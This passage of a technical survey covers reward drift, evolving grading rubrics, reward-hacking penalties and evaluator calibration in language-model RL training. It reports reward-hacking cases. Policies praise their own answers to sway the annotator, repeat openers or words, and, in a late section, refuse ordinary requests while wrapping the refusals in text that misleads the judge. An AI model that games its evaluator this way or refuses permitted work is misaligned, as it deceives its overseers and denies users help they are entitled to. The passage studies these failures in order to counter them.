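5. **Compare both reward models on the pairs held back.** Switch only if the candidate is clearly more accurate.

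A reward model's accuracy can fall without any drift. As the policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become closer in quality, which makes them harder for any reward model to rank. The comparison in the last step removes this effect by testing both models on the same pairs. It also estimates the gap in the derivation between the best fit to the old responses and the best fit to the current ones.

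At the 2023 prices that Lee and colleagues used, ten checks would cost $570, less than 1% of the cost of labelling every pair in a full online run.

The checks can be unevenly spaced. Christiano and colleagues collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so they collected the same number in each doubling of the training time. On that schedule, a run of 8,000 updates might have checks at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. This suits a policy that changes fastest at the start, but it leaves long gaps later, when overoptimisation is more likely. Adding a check whenever the KL divergence grows by a set amount would cover those gaps.

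The candidate reward model should train on all the annotator labels, old and new. Wolf and colleagues got their best results this way, but their rounds were equal in size, so new labels still made up a quarter of the data in the fourth round. If a developer adds 2,000 new pairs to 92,000 old ones, the new pairs make up only about 2% of the data and may have little effect. Repeating the new pairs or giving them more weight would help, and a second test on old pairs would show whether the reward model has become worse at judging those.

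Mutual-Taught also worked best when the reward model was retrained on a mixture of pairs. When Shi and colleagues retrained it only on earlier pairs ranked by the original reward model, the policy's AlpacaEval score fell by 6.3 points. Training only on the pairs comparing newer responses with older ones hurt the policy less but made the reward model slightly less accurate. Both studies trained each new reward model from the same base model instead of continuing from the last one, which avoids repeatedly fitting the old pairs.

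After switching reward models, the developer can continue training from the latest policy if an independent judge found that its quality was still rising. If its quality had begun to fall, an earlier checkpoint or the original model is safer. The developer also needs a new value network for PPO and must recompute any stored scores.

If the candidate reward model is no more accurate than the old one, drift probably isn't the problem. The annotator may be unable to tell the responses apart, and measuring how often its verdict changes when their order is swapped will help show whether it can.

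## Changing the grading criteria during training

An annotator can grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response, instead of comparing two responses. A frozen annotator doesn't drift as a reward model does, but its criteria can become less useful as the policy changes. Several recent systems therefore rewrite the criteria during training.

A rubric usually belongs to a single prompt. In the form most of these systems use, the reward for a response is

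$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Dividing by the total positive weight makes 1 the highest possible score.

### How fixed criteria wear out

A criterion is *saturated* when every response to a prompt gets full marks on it. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question about testing for carbon dioxide, and all eight pass criterion A, which requires mentioning that limewater turns milky. If A is the only criterion, every response scores 1, so the group average is 1 and every GRPO advantage is zero.

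We now add criterion B. It has the same weight as A, and only two responses pass it. The table gives the advantages with both criteria, with B alone, and with a new criterion C in place of A.

| Responses | A | B | C | Advantage with A and B | Advantage with B alone | Advantage with B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.89 |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.38 |
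| 3, 4, 5 | pass | fail | pass | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.38 |
| 6, 7, 8 | pass | fail | fail | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.13 |

Criterion A adds half a point to every score and to the average, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. Replacing it with C lets training distinguish response 1 from response 2, and responses 3 to 5 from the last three. A criterion that every response fails also has no effect, because it adds nothing to any score. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *EvoRubrics* that a fixed rubric can therefore fail early in a run because it is too strict for the policy, and late in the run because it is too easy.

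Fixed criteria also miss faults that nobody anticipated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a criterion that rewards mentioning the milky limewater. A response that does so still gets full marks if it then adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The paper also cites policies that learned to praise their own responses with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which led the annotator to mark the advice as relevant. Faults like these often go unpenalised because people who write rubrics mostly describe what a good response contains.

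### OnlineRubrics, step by step

OnlineRubrics, the method that Rezaei and colleagues propose, looks for missing criteria in the differences between responses. It starts from a rubric that people wrote for the prompt, with 10 criteria on average for general questions and 18 for expert science questions. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses from the current policy and eight from a *control* policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
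2. Pair them up. For each pair, OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Its instructions forbid criteria that neither response supports.
3. Merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Have a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, mark each of the policy's responses against the old and new criteria together.
5. Compute the rewards and update the policy with GRPO.

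The new criteria last for one update. When the same prompt comes up later, the method starts from the original rubric and looks for differences again.

A short derivation explains why adding criteria should help. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the policy gradient under true quality, $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Each missing criterion can change a response's reward by at most its own weight, so

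$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\, \|w_I\|_1.$$

Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers the bound, but only if the criterion is a real part of quality and has the right weight. Otherwise, it adds an error that the bound doesn't include.

Rezaei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and reported gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics. The first three columns give results for policies trained on general prompts, and the last two give results for policies trained on expert prompts and tested on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and school maths (GSM8K).

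| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
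| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Much of the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, comes from longer responses. It shrinks from 8.6 points to between 2.4 and 3.5 when the benchmark corrects for length. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain there is about four more correct answers. The gain of 4.1 points on Arena-Hard is probably the best evidence that the added criteria improved the responses.

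The two controls did about equally well, even though one of them, the policy from one step earlier, is almost the same model as the current policy. The method evidently doesn't need an older model for contrast, and two samples from nearly the same policy differ enough to suggest useful criteria. It is less clear whether comparing responses works better than reading them singly, because the single-response version was also given only the starting model's responses and none from the current policy.

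Other researchers haven't always reproduced the gains. When Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics on medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 5.9 with it and 15.8 with fixed reference rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored nearly the same with both, at 20.2 and 20.5 respectively. They ran each experiment once, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

### Keeping a pool of criteria

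*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) keeps new criteria in a pool instead of discarding them after one update, so any that stay useful can be used again. Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and academic papers and writes long reports with citations.

Before training, the system runs a search on each question and gives the results to a language model, which writes an initial set of criteria. These criteria apply throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's responses to a question, the material the policy retrieved and the existing criteria. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the existing ones don't cover, and negative criteria for undesirable behaviors. One such behavior was copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.

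To keep the pool from growing without limit, the system drops every added criterion on which all the responses scored the same after each round of scoring. It then ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of the responses' scores and keeps only the top few.

This ranking is biased toward criteria that split the responses evenly. For a pass-or-fail criterion and eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four pass and 0.33 when one fails, so a trivial difference between two halves of the group ranks above a serious error in a single response. The filter also drops any criterion that every response fails, though the policy may still need to learn it.

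Using only the initial criteria, without the evolving ones, lowered the average score over three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This is modest compared with the 11.7 points that reinforcement learning as a whole added to the average over four benchmarks. In a shorter test with fixed criteria, initial criteria written after a search led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for those written from the model's own knowledge.

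### Who writes the criteria

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu both rely on an outside model to write the criteria. Two systems with nearly identical names train the writer instead.

EvoRubrics, from Ding and colleagues, trains a rubric generator alongside the policy. Both use the same base model and differ only in small sets of added weights. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric is rewarded for spreading the answers' scores apart, covering varied criteria, resembling a reference rubric, and helping the policy revise its answers in ways that the reference rubric also rewards. The generator sees the prompt but not the policy's answers, so it adapts to the policy only through training.

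In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the policy itself writes the criteria. It generates eight responses to a prompt and, after reading them, proposes four sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the starting policy rejects invalid criteria, and a larger frozen model grades the responses against the rest. A set gets a higher reward if its criteria are valid, distinguish between the responses, and rank them much as the other three sets do. Useful criteria are added to a pool of at most ten per prompt, which is used alongside the original, fixed rubric.

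| System | Who writes new criteria | What the writer reads | Gain over fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | Pairs of responses and the rubric | 4.1 points on Arena-Hard |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | All responses, their search results and the rubric | Up to 2 points over three benchmarks |
| EvoRubrics | A generator trained with the policy | The prompt | 5.0 points (4B) and 2.5 (8B) on hard medical questions |
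| EvoRubric | The policy | Its responses and the existing criteria | 3.4 points (8B) and 2.1 (14B) over five benchmarks |

The gains in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Guan and colleagues compared models for writing criteria within one setup. Changing the criteria barely helped without a good writer. When an untrained model the size of the policy wrote the new criteria, the average score was only 0.3 points higher than with fixed criteria at 8 billion parameters, and 0.02 points higher at 14 billion. On the HealthBench medical benchmark, the score was 39.5 with the untrained writer, 42.3 with GPT-4.1 and 45.1 with the trained policy.

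Surprisingly, a small model wrote more useful criteria than GPT-4.1, plausibly because GPT-4.1 never learned which of its criteria had helped to separate responses. Human raters favored EvoRubric less clearly than the benchmark did. They preferred its answers on 24 of 50 prompts (48%) and those from the GPT-4.1 version on 19 (38%).

A policy that writes its own criteria could also drift toward criteria that are easy for it to meet. Ding and colleagues tested this by removing the reference rubrics from EvoRubrics. The 4-billion-parameter policy still improved from 12.6 to 18.9 on hard medical questions. But on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the share of requests it satisfied completely fell from 48% to 34%, while the policy trained with reference rubrics reached 54%. The reference rubrics seem to matter most for abilities that the training prompts don't exercise.

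### Replacing only what has worn out

Revising a rubric can also discard criteria that were still working. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing only saturated criteria. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write video scripts, generating eight for each request. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares them and writes a replacement, with at most three criteria replaced at a time. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the replacements, and the Qwen3 model learns from the new total. Criteria that every script fails stay in place, since they may describe something the model still has to learn.

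Replacing the grading criteria during training raised the average quality score from 72.0 with fixed rubrics to 75.8 when the new criteria described faults to avoid, and to 74.0 when they described qualities to aim for. Fault-based criteria also separated the scripts more often. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, which could favour the method, but human raters also preferred the method's scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric scripts in 13. An adaptation of DR Tulu's pool of criteria to the same task scored 70.4, below fixed rubrics, so whether revising the criteria helps can depend on how a system revises them.

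These comparisons are between whole training runs, in which policies and criteria diverge together. To isolate the effect of a single revision, Tian and colleagues ran a branching test with a second version of their method, which periodically revises one rubric shared by all requests of the same type. At the first revision, they copied the checkpoint and continued training it twice, once with the old rubric and once with the new one. Both branches started with the same optimiser state and random state and used the same order of data, and neither rubric changed again.

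The branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points on a 100-point scale after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. These are averages over three types of video, and the revised rubric finished ahead on each. The lead is small, and the test covers only one early revision per type, but the growing gap is hard to explain by anything except the criteria.

A criterion can appear saturated even though the policy still sometimes fails it. If the policy fails a criterion 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group will pass it in 66% of groups, and all four in 81%. When the experimenters rechecked requests from the first pass through the data, using eight fresh responses from the end of that pass, at least one of the eight failed the old criteria in 44% of cases. The new criteria distinguished between the fresh responses in 53% of cases, so they were only somewhat more informative than the old ones.

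However, the policy still mostly met the old requirements. Of the individual fresh scripts, 87% met all the replaced criteria, and 90% did by the end of training. Replacing a criterion only after it saturates on two visits to the same prompt would avoid some premature replacements but delay the others.

### Penalties for what a reward model wrongly rewards

Rubrics can also correct a reward model. In Dynalize, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the reward is

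$$r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,\sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows bad behaviour $j$. The list of behaviours starts empty. Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, each marked as above or below its group's average score. It looks for suspicious patterns among those above average, because training is about to reinforce them. A pattern must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller model checks every response for all the listed behaviours in one pass. The system retires a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

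The experiments covered clinical counselling, scored on the MindEval benchmark, and creative writing, scored on EQ-Bench. "End" is the average over the last quarter of a 200-step run.

| Reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, end | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, which is overoptimisation. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored MindEval, but the final gap was similar with another judge, Kimi-K3 (4.05 against 3.59).

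Dynalize can respond to a fault only after it appears. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty for that opening was added. A late penalty may also have little effect, because a penalty applied to every response in a group cancels out, as a saturated criterion does. With 16 responses per group, as in these runs, a behaviour that appears independently in 99% of responses appears in all 16 responses in about 85% of groups. The penalty works best while the policy still writes some responses without the fault.

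Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. From the training responses, they built about 15,000 preference pairs, each with a preferred response that triggered no penalty and a rejected response that triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 pairs. A policy trained on the new reward model showed the same rise and fall on MindEval, though its exploits were mostly different.

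Retraining may still work despite this result. They retrained the reward model only once, before the new run, whereas Wolf and colleagues reduced overoptimisation with repeated rounds of fresh labels. The preferred responses also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new pairs probably passed on its other errors. But the result is evidence that a list of known exploits isn't enough to make a reward model safe to optimise. The retrained model was about as accurate on the standard test set as before (78.6% against 78.5%), and neither figure indicated what the policy would exploit.

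### Shifting scores and bad criteria

Changing the criteria shifts the scores, as retraining a reward model does. This has little effect on GRPO, because it compares only responses to the same prompt in the same update. But every response in the group must be graded on the same criteria, so RARE rescores all eight scripts after replacing criteria.

The score shift matters more for anyone monitoring the run. RARE replaces a criterion only when every response got full marks on it, so a revision can lower rewards but never raise them, and the training curve may dip even though the policy hasn't got worse. Tian and colleagues limit the dip by giving each new criterion the same maximum score as the one it replaces. If three of a rubric's eight equally weighted criteria change, no reward can fall by more than 0.375. They use a looser safeguard for their shared rubric, accepting a revision if the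 average reward moves by no more than 0.35, which is over a third of the scale.

Limits like these keep the scale steady, but they don't make the scores comparable. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark results. The more reliable approach is to keep a separate set of prompts with fixed rubrics, as Rezaei and colleagues did, and use it to judge progress and choose checkpoints.

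Bad criteria are the more serious danger, because the policy learns to satisfy them. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues offer "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable detail that an updated rubric could reward, but the claim is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. New criteria can also carry a lot of weight. If all criteria count equally, adding eight to a rubric of ten gives the new ones 44% of the reward.

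Guan and colleagues had three annotators with experience of medical rubrics check the criteria in the final pools for 20 prompts. Without the frozen verifier, 39% were invalid, mostly because they conflicted with the facts, repeated other criteria, or imposed style or length requirements that the prompt didn't support. With the verifier, 5% were invalid. Removing the verifier lowered the score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, from 53.8 to 47.8, which is below the untrained model's 49.3. Training with unchecked criteria can therefore be worse than not training. On HealthBench, the score fell by only 2 points.

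A verifier may still miss a criterion that sounds reasonable but does harm. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added such criteria to good rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, the model chose the better version 40% of the time when it read only the rubrics, and 91% when it compared responses written to satisfy each version.

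Their method tests each proposed criterion before accepting it. A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it to break only that criterion. If a judge prefers the original, the criterion may be useful, or the edit may just have damaged a good response. So the model also writes the best response it can that breaks the criterion, then edits that response to meet the criterion. The method accepts the criterion only if the judge prefers the compliant version in both comparisons. For a multiple-choice question about prime numbers, the method rejected a requirement to check the options in two separate steps, because adding the steps did not improve a good one-step answer.

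Policies trained on the resulting rubrics generally did better than those trained on rubrics from other methods. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 57.4 for the best alternative and 54.1 for rubrics written in one attempt. But Yang and colleagues finished every rubric before training began, so nobody has yet shown that the test is practical to run during training. Testing each proposed criterion takes at least four responses and two comparisons, while writing and scoring RARE's replacements added only 7.8% to the calls made to outside models during training. Running the test in the background, as Dynalize does with its proposals, would keep it from delaying training.

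## Calibration of rewards as the policy changes

When a developer retrains a reward model or rewrites a rubric, a score of 0.8 may no longer mean the same thing. The same can happen with a frozen evaluator, because the answers it scores keep changing. Depending on the algorithm that uses the scores, such a change may have no effect on training or may ruin it.

### Two measures of calibration

An evaluator that outputs probabilities is calibrated if answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of right answers in each bin:

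$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{mean score}_b\,\big|.$$

Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.10. The policy then learns to write more answers that the evaluator scores highly. Now 180 answers score 0.9 but only 60% of them are right, while the other 20 score 0.6 and are still right 60% of the time. The calibration error is now 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The training curve shows the average score rising from 0.75 to 0.87, even though accuracy has fallen from 65% to 60%.

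Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.6 would bring the error down to zero, but the evaluator would then give every answer the same score. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that a constant equal to the overall accuracy always has an ECE of zero. They therefore compare evaluators by measures that also reward telling answers apart, such as the *Brier score*:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (p_i-y_i)^2,$$

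where $p_i$ is the evaluator's probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer is right with probability $q$, the expected penalty is lowest when the evaluator says exactly $q$, so exaggerating never pays. In the example the score worsens from 0.245 to 0.321. A constant 0.6 would get 0.24 on the second set of answers, so by then the evaluator is doing worse than one that never reads them.

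A Bradley-Terry reward model's calibration has to be tested differently, on pairs of responses, because its score for a single response isn't a probability. When Agnihotri and Kapoor put one strong reward model's raw scores through the sigmoid function, the results averaged 0.90 on answers that were right 47% of the time. In a pairwise test, when a calibrated model predicts an 80% chance that one response wins, the annotator should prefer that response 80% of the time.

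An annotator's calibration also depends on how the developer extracts the probability. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to state the probability that one response was better than another and got an average calibration error of 0.12. The probabilities of its verdict tokens, which many RLAIF systems use, had an error of 0.27.

### Which errors affect which algorithms

Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 get GRPO advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding 0.1 to all four scores does not change the advantages. Swapping the highest and lowest scores makes the policy less likely to write the best of the four responses and more likely to write the worst.

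A perfectly calibrated evaluator can therefore be useless for training. Suppose a policy solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. An evaluator that gives 0.8 to every answer to the first problem and 0.2 to every answer to the second is perfectly calibrated, but all its GRPO advantages are zero. A badly calibrated evaluator can still be useful. One that gives 0.3 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one produces the same GRPO advantages as an answer key. Landesberg's overall correlation was misleading for the same reason, since 81% of the variance in reference quality was between prompts.

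The size of the scores matters when training weighs them against a KL penalty. Doubling every score turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}[2r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; 2\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

which has the same best policy as the original scores with half the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores 1 point above another becomes 7.4 times likelier relative to it. With a gap of 2 points it becomes 55 times likelier.

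Retraining a reward model can easily change the scale of its rewards. If a developer switches to an annotator with the same preferences but more consistent judgments, the new reward model may rank every response as before but with gaps between rewards that are twice as wide. Longer training can also widen these gaps. An overconfident reward model therefore weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, even when $\beta$ is unchanged.

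| Change in the scores | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | PPO with a KL penalty | DPO on newly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount added to every response to a prompt | No effect | No effect | Same best policy, but the value network has to relearn | No effect |
| All scores doubled | No effect | Like halving the penalty | Like halving the penalty | No effect |
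| Better response scored below a worse one | Trains the policy the wrong way | Trains the policy the wrong way | Trains the policy the wrong way | Trains the policy the wrong way |

Many PPO implementations also standardise the advantages within each small batch, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes. This doesn't undo the doubling, because the KL penalty is already part of the reward before standardisation. The division scales the penalty and the rest of the reward by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

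### Keeping scores on one scale

The standard protection is to pick a set of responses before training and have every evaluator score it. The policy then trains on rescaled scores, $z=(r-\mu)/\sigma$ as in Motif, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the evaluator's scores on this set.

Suppose the old reward model has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the reference set, and the new one has 3 and 1. A response that scores 2 under the old model and 5 under the new one gets $z=2$ both times. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used samples from the starting model as the reference set and trained its reward model 20 times in a run, starting each time from a new random output layer. Without normalisation, each of those layers could have put rewards on a different scale. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved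 RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code normalises scores with a fixed dataset this way.

Some systems instead normalize rewards with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) recommends this to reduce the variance of PPO's gradients. But the average reward is then zero in every batch, so the reward curve can't show progress. The scale also changes as the policy's responses become more alike. If the standard deviation of their rewards falls from 1 to 0.25, the same difference in quality counts four times as much, as if the developer had cut $\beta$ to a quarter of its value. Running averages, which ONI uses, have the same problem, but it develops more slowly.

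Normalising scores against a fixed reference set puts different reward models on the same scale while preserving their disagreements about particular responses. If the average normalised score of the policy's current responses drops from 2.0 to 0.8 when a new reward model replaces the old one, the new model is probably giving lower scores to responses that the old one overrated. Rescaling the scores so that the two averages match would remove this correction.

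*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had a second safeguard for some of its runs, which adjusted $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence near a target:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\left(1+0.1\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\right).$$

If the scores double, the policy moves past the target and $\beta$ rises by up to 2% at each adjustment. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments, so the controller corrects for a change of scale, but the policy can move too far in the meantime.

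Neither safeguard fixes a poor reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that PPO training progressed similarly with and without reward scaling.

### A calibrated reward on a changing policy

Developers usually measure calibration on stored benchmarks. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured it on the policy's own answers throughout a training run. They checked each answer against the answer key and gave the result zero weight in training.

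Their evaluator is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra output layer that reads the model's internal state and assigns probabilities to a list of options. It sees a maths problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". They average over both orders of the options and then adjust the probability $p$ with two fitted numbers:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

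They fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze them. For comparison they built a *softmax judge*, whose scores come from the ordinary next-token probabilities, using the same base model, prompt and fitting procedure. The fit turned a raw 0.9 into 0.85 for the first evaluator and 0.69 for the softmax judge. The fitted curve always rises, so it changes the gaps between responses' scores but not their order.

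The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 GRPO steps with each reward and wrote 25,600 answers per run.

| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Brier score | MATH500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward had about half the error of the softmax judge, and the policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the answer key. But it beat the policy trained with the softmax judge by only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), so the gain from the more accurate reward was small and may be zero.

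The main reason is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was nothing useful to rank. The better evaluator could make a difference only in the other groups. When just one answer in a group was right, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge. These runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have amplified small differences among eight right answers.

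In a second experiment, the policy trained only on problems that it mostly failed. The evaluator had been slightly underconfident on the full problem set but was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when 17% were. Training on its scores, with partial credit for correct steps, raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key.

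One explanation fits both errors. If right and wrong answers each look the same as before but the share of right answers changes from $a_0$ to $a_1$, then a calibrated evaluator should shift its log-odds by

$$\mathrm{logit}(a_1)-\mathrm{logit}(a_0).$$

About 36% of the answers used for fitting were right. If only 17% of the policy's answers are right, the log-odds shift is −1.0, and an answer that should have scored 0.5 should now score 0.27. On the full problem set, the policy was right far more than 36% of the time, so the shift goes the other way and the frozen evaluator appears to score answers too low. Training is supposed to raise the policy's accuracy, so successful training causes some miscalibration of this kind. It didn't build up in the main run, where the evaluator's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, but that run improved the policy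 by only a few points.

Calibration fitted on one subject can also fail on another. With calibration fitted on maths, code answers that the evaluator had originally scored above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers cut the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090. The remaining error may arise because a model can't always tell whether code is correct without running it.

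### Ties, accuracy and the trained policy

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how an annotator reports its verdicts and evaluated both the verdicts and the policies trained on them. They used medical and scientific questions with rubrics, two small policies and two annotators, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the *tie rate*, the share of response pairs in a group that have equal rewards. For example, if six responses get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties, or 54%. They also measured the share of groups in which every reward is the same.

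Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than a true-or-false verdict in all eight training settings. Policies trained with the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B. Yet in all four settings tested, GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed less with those of stronger models than its true-or-false verdicts did. The two agreement figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating that is off by one point counts as 90% right and a wrong verdict counts as zero. The finer scale seems to have helped the policy without making the annotator more accurate.

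Checking all the criteria in one call saves money but gives less information. In one science setting with the smaller annotator, using a single call raised the tie rate from 32.5% to 57.0% and the share of uniform groups from 4.7% to 25.3%. Across the study, the single call led to a better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Ties alone don't determine how well a trained policy performs, though. For one policy on medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B produced ties in 34.8% of pairs when it wrote a critique before its verdict and in 69.4% when it gave only the verdict. The two policies had almost identical test scores (0.261 and 0.262 on one test, 0.321 and 0.323 on the other). A developer should treat a high tie rate as a reason to investigate, and compare short training runs before adopting a finer scale.

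Having the annotator give its verdict before its critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was clearest with the smaller annotator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak annotator writes its critique first, mistakes in the critique can lead it to the wrong verdict.

Reasoning before scoring seems more useful when an evaluator has learned to do it well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 evaluators to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies against those evaluators and had the gold-standard judge score the policies. Agreement in the table runs up to 100.

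| Evaluator used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Never gets high |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

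Agreement on stored responses did not predict what happened in training. Two of the evaluators differed by only 0.1 points in agreement but led to opposite results, and the one with the highest agreement led to overoptimisation.

Liu and colleagues read the strongest policy's responses and found that its apparent success came from learning to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusals with text that misled the judge. This tactic still worked when the gold-standard judge's instructions warned about it. The same policy also beat a strong baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the policy's training.

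### A fixed evaluator with changing inputs

An evaluator can lose accuracy even when no policy is optimising against it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term *judge drift* for when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it rates have changed. They had language models rate shop-chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, rewrote the rating prompt at intervals using human ratings, and abruptly changed the mix of conversations after item 214 of 500.

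In one of these tests, a prompt with a revised rubric had a median error of 0.36 points just before the change and 1.10 just after it. Its error was 55% lower than that of the original, untuned prompt before the change and 78% higher afterwards. Tuning an evaluator closely to recent outputs can therefore make it more prone to error when the outputs change, as they do throughout a training run.

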